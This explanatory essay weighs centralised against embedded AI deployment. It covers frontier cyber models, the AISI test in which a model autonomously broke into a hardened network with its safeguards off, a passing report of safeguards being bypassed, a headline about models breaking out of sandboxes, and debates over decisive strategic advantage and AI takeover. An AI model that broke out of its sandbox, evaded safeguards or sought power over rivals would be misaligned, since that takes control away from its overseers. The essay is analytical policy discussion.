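# Deploying AI locally to protect people or centrally to maximise capability

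## The two choices: where AI runs and what it is for

Deployment means using an AI system for real tasks, as distinct from training or testing it. It can take very different forms, even in two cybersecurity projects that both aim to keep intruders out of systems people depend on. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to a few dozen large organisations, which used it to search software for flaws. In the other example, a technician helps the staff of a rural water utility change the passwords on the equipment that runs their pumps, with or without a small AI model on a laptop.

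Deploying AI involves separate choices about location and aim. Arguments about powerful AI often combine them into two rival philosophies, one favouring a few strong institutions and the other many small helpers. Location means where the capability and control over it sit. In a centralised deployment, a few institutions run the system and decide who may use it and for what. In an embedded deployment, a local organisation runs or adapts the system, and the people doing the work know the local conditions. The aim may be to protect people, or to achieve the greatest capability and a decisive result in a conflict or crisis. Armies also choose between aims. A population-centric strategy, for example, puts the security of civilians before the destruction of enemy forces.

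In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg asks both questions: who will have access to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability), and what will people direct it towards? He wants to spread access widely, and he expects the people who get it to invent things, start businesses and keep one another's power in balance. Perhaps they will, but his two answers don't have to go together. Someone could support wide access but doubt the results he expects, since some of those people will want to do harm. Someone else could consistently want a few institutions to hold the strongest systems and use them only for protection.

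AI can run locally or centrally, and its aim can be to protect people or to maximise capability, so there are four combinations. One of the four examples in the table is a real product, a model for finding exploitable software flaws and developing fixes, which OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November 2026. The other three are illustrations.

| | Aim: protecting people | Aim: greatest capability and a decisive result |
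|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | OpenAI keeps GPT‑6 Cyber on its own servers and offers it to trusted defenders, who find and fix flaws | A government reserves its strongest model for itself and uses it to disable a rival's networks |
| **Embedded** | A water utility's staff use a small model on site to check their equipment for weak passwords | A drone unit runs a targeting model on its own aircraft to destroy enemy vehicles |

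The aim depends on how a model is used, so one model can move from the left column to the right while running on the same servers. A case from December 2026 comes close to this. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Anthropic said that its unreleased Claude models had identified a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on, though nobody can yet turn the findings into a practical attack. Days later, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement in which US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies told the government and publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption, which puts the episode in the protective column. A state that made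 the same discovery could have kept quiet and read its rivals' messages. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of decrypting it later.

Local systems are not inherently more peaceful than central ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, notes that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to help with cyber operations. If such a group moves from a hosted service to a model on its own machines, that model is an embedded deployment in the plain sense of the term, run by people who know their conditions very well. No provider can then monitor the group's use or cut it off.

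Most people who want a decisive lead want it because they think it would eventually keep people safe, so they would say that their aim is to protect people too. To keep the columns distinct, "aim" here means the result that the operators work towards directly and would judge themselves by. By this definition, a general who hopes that crushing the enemy will bring peace is still aiming at a decisive result.

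### Who holds the strongest models

In early December 2026, three American companies hold the strongest models that anyone has released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Between those dates, Google announced that it was opening its best model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). All three companies practise tiered access, giving users more or fewer capabilities according to who they are and what the provider has verified about them. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026); anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards,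 while organisations must apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Google started with defenders, showing Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Carbon also went to selected cyber experts before Google offered it to subscribers on its top plan and to paying developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. OpenAI gave ordinary paying subscribers GPT-6.2 Astra on the first day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), but its cyber functions require a separate check, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The companies' own staff can use models that no customer can, as the encryption findings showed.

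### Downloading, running and controlling a model

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. Most frontier developers keep the file on servers they control and let customers send requests to the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer can never take it back.

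Open models tend to be weaker and much cheaper than closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, and that Carbon cost about 13 times as much per task. DeepSeek built Flash to be cheap, so the gap between the best closed and open models is smaller than these scores suggest.

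Downloading a model, running it locally and controlling it are three different things. Downloading only gives an organisation a copy. A village clinic, for example, might download a model but have no machine that can run it. Running the model locally means doing the computation on the organisation's own hardware, which can keep patient records in the building and keep the system working when the internet fails. Controlling the model means deciding what it may do, who may use it, when it changes and when it stops.

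An AI model can run in one place and be controlled from another. Suppose a vendor installs a sealed box containing a model at a water utility, sends updates from its headquarters and can switch the box off remotely. The utility runs the model locally but controls very little. Suppose instead that a charity rents a server in another country, loads an open model onto it and adapts the model to its own work. Nothing runs on the charity's premises, yet the charity decides nearly everything about how the system behaves, although the server's owner could still shut it down.

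Users of hosted models have the least control. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two earlier Anthropic models, after researchers found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. If the danger was serious, this is a pretty good argument for centralised deployment, because a developer could not have suspended a model whose file had been published. But a hospital that had built its routines around one of those models would have had an outage it could not prevent.

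The provider also controls what customers can do request by request, under rules that it writes and can change. When someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), automatic filters block the request and Anthropic answers with the older Opus 4.8 instead, as described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service, can use Mythos through it without joining the cybersecurity verification programme.

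For the same reason, wide access doesn't amount to embedded deployment. Zuckerberg writes that "rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely". His plan is a service with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Every user could direct their own agent, which is a real kind of freedom. But Meta would presumably still run the machines and set the terms of the auction, so the deployment would be centralised in terms of where the AI runs.

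### Attack, defence and resilience

How much it matters where AI runs depends a lot on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending at a given state of technology. If defending is easier, spreading a capability does limited damage, because defenders with the same tools can mostly protect themselves. Each additional holder is more worrying if attacking is easier.

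The newest evidence comes from tests of AI as an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether AI models could find one by themselves. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, UNIAN reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

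The test has several limitations. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would behave differently. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, UNIAN reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy was probably better defended than many real company networks. The larger limitation for judging the offence–defence balance is that the test measured the cost of attacking, but not what it would have cost a defender with the same model to find and close the weak points first.

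Societal resilience is broader than cyber defence and includes a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, stop using obsolete ones and regularly practise responding to an attack, so that they are prepared if their defences fail. An organisation can do all of this without a frontier model, and the work is much closer to the technician's visit to the water utility than to an AI company's product launch.

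People who favour concentration often have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or stop all rivals. A smaller lead can still be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly survey of AI news, argues that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if the closed models of American firms did not have a large lead. The lead he has in mind keeps dangerous discoveries away from people who would misuse them. It would not have to be large enough to overpower a rival state, so an argument for it does not by itself justify seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

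### What would count as success

People who aim at protection consider a deployment successful if fewer people are harmed than would have been without it. For example, fewer towns might lose their water after a break-in, or fewer patients might be turned away because a hospital's computers are down. For those who aim at capability, success means having a capability that no rival can match for long enough to settle whatever they wanted to settle.

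Most of the numbers that companies publish measure activity rather than protection. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of 1,829 software flaws, and the model found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. That is roughly 150 more flaws, but other people had already published all the flaws in the benchmark, so the test measured the model's skill and made nobody safer. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who described work on the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, and that each round of repairs had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The decline in remaining bugs is closer to a measure of protection, because it describes the state of Firefox rather than the model's output.

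Even there, finding a flaw protects people only if several other things happen. Someone has to confirm the flaw and write a working fix, the maker has to ship it, and users have to install it. The flaw also has to be one that an attacker would otherwise have found and used against someone, which is probably not true of most flaws. If news of a flaw gets out and the fix comes late, finding it can leave people worse off.

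User counts have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems each week. Use is very uneven, at more than half the population in some countries and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures help show who is being left out, but the total includes both people who use AI to check whether an email is a scam and people who use it to write scam emails. Similarly, Hindustan Times reports that Google's programme for cyber defenders has 650 partners, but that number doesn't show how much each partner repairs.

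Benchmark scores don't show that any company has a capability its rivals can't match, either. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index by one point when Google introduced it. Within weeks, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same firm's ranking and Carbon scored 60, news.at reported, and OpenAI then released a newer model. The index also doesn't measure whether the leader could prevent others from acting.

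Researchers can measure protection directly, but doing so is slow. They would have to compare the number of break-ins, outages and injuries at, for example, water utilities that received help with the number at similar utilities that did not. Victims often don't report incidents, which makes the counts unreliable. Serious incidents are also rare at any single utility, so a comparison of a few hundred utilities over several years could easily find no difference even if the help was worthwhile.

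## The case for concentrating capability, step by step

People who want to concentrate AI capability usually start by predicting that someone will build superintelligence fairly soon, whether or not anyone knows how to make it safe. If so, it matters who gets there first and how far behind the others are. A careful developer with a long lead can stop to check its work without losing the race, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rivals.

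Turning that thought into a plan takes five steps. A country or a group of companies pools its researchers and compute (computing power). Pooling gives it a lead over its rivals. It uses that lead to gain the power to stop or overpower them. Throughout, it protects the system from theft and keeps it under human control. Afterwards, it shares the benefits with everyone outside the project. A plan that fails halfway can be worse than no plan. For example, if a project builds the strongest AI in the world and someone steals the file, the thief then has that AI too.

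### Three versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its main concept, the decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether any project gets one depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes decades, rivals have time to spy, copy and catch up, and several projects will probably get there together. If it takes days or weeks, a project only a few months ahead finishes before the next one starts. Bostrom was describing a possibility more than recommending a policy, and he favours international collaboration over a race.

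In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that by about 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), much as it did with the atomic bomb. He also thinks it should. He wants the US to have a lead, partly to keep China from gaining military dominance and partly to allow time for safety. He argues that a project two years ahead can use some of that time to take precautions, but one only two months ahead has almost no time to spare.

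The newest version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2026 post *Against SURA* set off a long dispute among people who worry about AI. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which says that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect everyone else to carry on. Alexander's first choice is an agreed global pause, which he calls plan A, and his plan C is what to do without one.

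Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sums up plan C in four stages in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that are serious about alignment (making an AI's goals match human values) race as far ahead as they can of companies that aren't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and they release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice much the same as an open bid for dominance.

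Plan C sounds more modest than Aschenbrenner's project because the companies use their lead for research and don't have to overpower anyone while they do it. But it is much less clear what happens after they release their safe AI, when the careless companies may be weeks away from building a dangerous one. The safe AI might stop them, which would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Or it might strengthen everyone's defences so much that a dangerous AI could do little harm. That would use concentrated capability to protect people, but it would have to work very quickly.

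Alexander answers people who find it strange to build the thing they fear by comparing it to war. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he writes that war is evil and countries should do everything they can to avoid it, but that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or ask good people to desert its army. Pace thinks a better comparison is a government that finds drug cartels arming to overthrow it. A militia is also arming to overthrow the government before the cartels can, and promises to arrest them and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government, having stopped the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

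Shells that a factory sends to Ukraine are unlikely to kill the Ukrainians who fire them, but an AI that nobody can control would be about as deadly whoever had built it. So Alexander's analogy works only to the extent that a careful company is more likely to keep control of its AI, which depends on engineering and on how companies behave under pressure.

### What pooling would gain

Compute is the easiest part of the argument to put a number on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose that *k* equally large projects merge. The merged project immediately has *k* times the compute of each one, an amount that each would otherwise have reached after *t* years, where 5 to the power *t* equals *k*. So

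*t* = ln *k* / ln 5

Merging two equal projects gains ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. Merging three gains about 8 months, and merging five gains a full year. A project that absorbs another half its size gains only about 3 months.

The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that compute alone sets capability and that the merged project can put all its compute into one model. Developers also find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. If these improvements are worth another factor of three each year, total progress is equivalent to fifteenfold annual growth in compute, and doubling the compute gains only ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, or about 3 months.

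Pooling talent could make up some of the difference, because each company presumably has techniques the others haven't discovered, and the merged staff would know all of them. However, Davidson and Hadshar, who analyse what would change if the West had a single AGI project, expect such a project to be more bureaucratic and think having fewer projects could reduce innovation. The gain also can't be repeated once every project on one side has merged, and a rival country can cancel much of the advantage by merging its own projects.

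### How large a lead there is to build on

The released models suggest that the leading American companies are very close in capability. Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Fable on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and came within three points of it on the Artificial Analysis index. If three companies can overtake one another within a month or so, none of them has a big enough lead to take a long pause safely.

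Scores like these could understate the real lead, because the companies' own staff have access to stronger, unreleased models. A company might be several months ahead without outsiders knowing. Its managers might not know either, because they can't see their rivals' internal models. This is a serious problem for plan C, which requires the companies to judge when the last possible moment has arrived.

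Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises plan C in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes. He assumes a lead of 6 to 12 months and finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment in that time. By the calculation above, merging all three leading American companies would add about 8 months at most. That is within Habryka's range, but only if all three are on the careful side. If one stays out and keeps racing, the other two gain about 5 months on it by merging.

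The lead also depends on how rivals respond. Davidson and Hadshar distinguish racing among Western companies from racing between the United States and China. A single Western project would presumably reduce racing among the companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation could also slow separate companies down without a merger. A merger would also remove the benefits of competition, which leads companies to inspect one another's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

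The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead should reduce the pressure to race, so speeding up now might make it easier to slow down later. But China might centralise in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Davidson and Hadshar also argue that a government which had justified a merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial time, even with a large lead. They conclude that the effect could go either way, but their best guess is that racing would intensify.

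### Turning a lead into power over rivals

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI started to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how far this has gone. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people changed their forecasts substantially after it came out. In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building ever better AI) now happens in 2027. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz takes the risk seriously but thinks people have changed their minds too much.

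If the fast forecasts are right, Bostrom's argument gets stronger, because the first project to reach an intelligence explosion could get far ahead before anyone reacted. But that project would then have very little time for the safety work that was supposed to justify its lead. If progress were slower, it would have more time for that work, but its rivals would also have more time to catch up. The full argument therefore requires progress to be fast enough to preserve the lead and slow enough to allow the safety work.

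Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that technology can settle a conflict. An American-led coalition with much newer weapons defeated Iraq's army with very few losses. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, however, argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's weapons had such an extreme effect because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to give warning of attacks. He argues that a more skilled army with the same equipment would have done far better.

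In most wars, governments also fight for limited aims and hold back some of their military power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb. The United States later failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan against enemies with much weaker technology. Bostrom himself gives reasons why a government might not use a decisive advantage, including doubt about whether it would succeed and the burden of keeping control afterwards.

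Defenders of the argument can reply that a superintelligence could plan campaigns and find an enemy's mistakes, and so supply the skill that Biddle thinks technology depends on. This seems right for a system far enough beyond human ability. But such a system would still need aircraft, factories and people willing to follow its plans, unless it could disarm a rival through software alone. Nobody knows whether it could, and no historical case is similar enough to settle the question.

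Rivals would also have a reason to act before the project finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. A state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can begin with espionage, then secretly spoil the rival's training runs, attack its power supply through computer networks, and finally bomb its data centres. They argue that because every great power can do this to the others, none can count on finishing, so none should try. They think a giant government project would be an especially bad idea, because satellites could see it being built and missiles could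 reach it.

This kind of deterrence has a weakness that nuclear deterrence mostly lacks, because a rival's progress can be hard to detect. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but an AI project's most important advance might be a better algorithm, which wouldn't show up in satellite photographs. Sabotage also only delays a project that can rebuild elsewhere. A supporter of concentration might conclude that a secretive, well-defended project could succeed, but a nuclear-armed rival that can't tell how close the project is may strike early. So Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doesn't guarantee that bids for dominance will fail, but it gives good reason to expect that an obvious bid would be very dangerous for the country making it.

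### Keeping the system secure and under control

Davidson and Hadshar think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems to defend than several projects would and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier, before the defences were ready. Some weak points also become more numerous as a project adds employees and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined.

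They can't tell which effect is larger overall, but they distinguish China from less capable thieves. Better security would probably keep out criminal groups and weaker states, whose motives wouldn't change much. China has far more resources and would have much more reason to attack once the United States had put everything into one project. So centralising is more likely to slow the spread of dangerous AI to many people than to keep it from China. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, which would shrink the advantage of merging.

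The builders also have to keep control of the AI, which is a more complex problem than preventing theft, and racing makes it harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of this. Each team has a level of capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI turns out to be safe.

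Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team will drop its precautions to have any chance of winning. The stronger team can then take precautions only up to the size of its lead and still be sure of winning. A lead of 0.8 lets it build an AI that is 80% likely to be safe, but with a lead of 0.2 it knowingly accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because it thinks losing would be just as bad. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger.

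This supports concentration up to a point, since a merger removes a competitor and can lengthen the lead. But a merger that frightens another country into racing shortens the lead and increases hostility. The model also assumes that precautions work if a team takes them. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a long lead gives a project time to look for a method, but it may not find one.

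Alexander told Habryka that a really good version of plan C would have a 90% or better chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and cut it to a little less than half, because he thinks a well-run plan C is a much better world than the one he expects. That leaves a risk of just under 12.5%, which roughly fits the 90% figure. But the figure is a rough adjustment to a rough estimate, and the plan that people actually carry out may not be the really good one.

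The method behind plan C is for developers to string together temporary safety measures until AI systems can take over alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks this could work but could also easily fail. The method may be unsound, or the companies may carry it out badly, which he considers very likely given how they work now. Followers of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are more pessimistic. They think that alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first try, and that AI systems asked to do the research would miss something essential.

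The companies also have to stop when the time comes. Irving (2026) observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do. He is discussing agreements to pause if others do, but the point seems to apply at least as well to plan C. A company would have to decide, probably during its most successful year, that its next model is dangerous and that the careless companies are far enough behind for it to stop.

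### Using a lead to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the most prominent account of how a company near the front should use its position, the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

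A second part followed later in the year. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. The essay lists five elements he wants as a minimum in any AI law.

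Here a lead gives its holder influence without the need to overpower a rival, and the holder can give some of the lead away. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to keep racing to set an example from the front, which encourages the others to race as well. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can also set an example from second place. That weakens the case for staying ahead, because a company that only wants others to copy its practices doesn't need the strongest model.

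Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill the company had been circulating privately. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to one federal court and proved an imminent risk. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would mean proving the whole case again. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to get an order. The government would keep other powers, such as export controls. Still, if one of the most safety-minded companies wants outsiders to have so little power to halt training, plan C depends even more on the companies restraining themselves.

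Slowing down may not require a winner. Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of unilateral pausing. In the version Irving defends, one company stops its capability research on its own terms and moves its staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't follow, it starts training again. The company would lose some ground, but it would find out whether its rivals were willing to stop. Under plan C, nobody would find this out until the most dangerous moment.

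A lasting pause would require governments to act. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) introduces a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group proposes to stop making chips that can train frontier models, gradually retire most or all of the existing ones, and replace them with chips that can run approved models but aren't practical for training new ones. It thinks such a pause could last at least a decade, but assumes that world leaders would want to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too or that they would detect cheating in time. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. If he is wrong to doubt it, most of the case for plan C no longer holds.

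### Sharing the benefits afterwards

Supporters of concentration generally promise that everyone will gain in the end. Bostrom argues that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build it themselves. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

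The nuclear comparison leaves out a difference in bargaining power. In the 1950s the United States needed its allies' economies and had a nuclear-armed rival that made competing offers. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rival and might need very little from anyone. Its leaders could keep the promise out of decency, but nobody else could make them keep it.

Davidson and Hadshar also see the clearest downside of a single project here. A monopoly would lack the strong incentives that competing companies have to sell good products to many people at low prices. One project would also work more closely with the government than several could, if only because there is just one President to deal with. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize permanent power.

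Good design could reduce some of these problems. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, while the law kept the project itself out of media and political lobbying. A competing company has to serve its customers to survive, but Davidson and Hadshar worry that only policy would bind the project, which could drop the rules once it held enormous power. They have not seen a plan that would reliably prevent this.

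They think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say that a higher figure could change the balance. But a higher figure strengthens the case for a single project only if the project would make that disaster less likely. They doubt it would do so by much, since they expect China to speed up in response.

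## The case for spreading protection, step by step

People who favour spreading AI want many organisations to be able to protect themselves and the people around them, so that no one relies too much on a single institution's goodwill, such as one project's promise to share.

The case for spreading protection usually combines three claims: local people know what needs protecting, many defenders leave no single target, and many holders of a capability check one another. Because these claims concern knowledge, failure and power respectively, evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a water engineer may know her pumps better than anyone else but be unable to restrain a superpower.

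### What local people know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner can collect it all. The same seems true of the knowledge needed to protect people. The staff of a water utility know that one old pump supplies the hospital and that the night operator logs in from home, but a model in a distant data centre has this information only if someone provides it.

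Someone could tell a central model what local people know. Hayek's argument about local knowledge is therefore a reason to involve local people, but it is a reason to give them their own model only if their knowledge is hard to pass on. Sometimes it is, because it's confidential, changes by the hour, or has never been put into words. Local people also need the money and authority to act on what they know.

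Where AI should be deployed also depends on the danger. A hidden flaw in a pump controller is the same in every town that bought the controller, and a central team with a frontier model is much more likely to find it than a town's staff. But the staff know when they can take the pump offline to install the fix. In cases like this, local knowledge supports dividing the work between the centre and the town.

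### What many separate defenders gain

Suppose 100 towns depend on one central system with a 5% chance of failing in any year. On average, five towns a year lose their water. If each town instead has its own system with the same 5% chance of failing, the average is still five. At least one town will almost certainly (99.4%) have an outage in a given year, but the chance that all 100 will is practically zero.

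So in this example, separate systems prevent the worst case without reducing the average harm. That is valuable because neighbours can lend water tankers and engineers to five affected towns, but not to 100 at once.

The advantage disappears if small systems are much easier to break into. If each system had a 20% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 20 towns would lose their water each year. The advantage also depends on the failures being independent. If all 100 towns download the same flawed model, an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it in every town.

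### When holders can check one another

Many holders of AI can restrain one another only if they have roughly similar strength, some way to notice abuse, and the will to act when they see it. A thousand organisations with weak models can't do much to restrain one with a very strong model.

Whether their strength stays similar depends on how AI grows. Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who criticised plan C, explained on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Its owner could then find all the other improvements first and take over.

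A simple equation shows how quickly a lead can widen. If capability *x* grows at the rate *x*², a project starting at *x*₀ reaches 1 / (1/*x*₀ − *t*) after time *t*. Suppose one project starts at 1 and its rival at 0.9. At *t* = 0.9 they have reached 10 and 4.7, and at *t* = 0.99 they have reached 100 and 8.3, so an 11% lead has become a twelvefold one. Nothing real could follow this equation for long, since the leader's capability would be infinite at *t* = 1, but an intelligence explosion might resemble it for a while.

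Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage also depends on the speed of growth. Very fast growth could destroy a balance of power even if the technology was widespread at the start.

Powerful groups might also have less control than this picture assumes. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays*, notes from a reading group on Buterin's later work, records that some members thought everyone was losing control to complexity, and that this explained the present better than a contest between powerful groups. If they are right, adding more holders of power wouldn't restore control to anyone.

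### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some reduce the damage that others cause. Companies that maximise profit won't automatically choose the right ones, so he thinks people have to deliberately develop technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

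Buterin takes the harm of delay seriously. His chart of life expectancy shows even the world wars as dips in a century of enormous improvement. He asked people on three platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay if a technology were too dangerous for general use. Yet they overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever monopolist he offered them. Polls like this mostly reach people who already follow him, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

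The programme covers four kinds of defence. Against physical threats, Buterin wants infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains break. Against disease, he favours cleaner indoor air and testing wastewater for early signs of an outbreak. For cybersecurity, he favours cryptographic tools, such as proofs that let someone confirm a fact without seeing the private data behind it. Against misinformation, he likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

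Nobody needs a frontier model to benefit from any of these. An air filter protects everyone in the room, including people who have never heard of it, and is of almost no use to an attacker. The most attractive feature of d/acc is that it spreads protection without having to spread the ability to do harm.

Buterin thinks that strong defences also help freedom. He thinks island powers are more likely than powers on the open steppe to value democracy, trade and open-mindedness. He is probably partly right, but Britain was very hard to invade and still conquered a large part of the world. A country that feels safe behind its defences may also feel safer attacking others, which is why nuclear powers worry about one another's missile defences.

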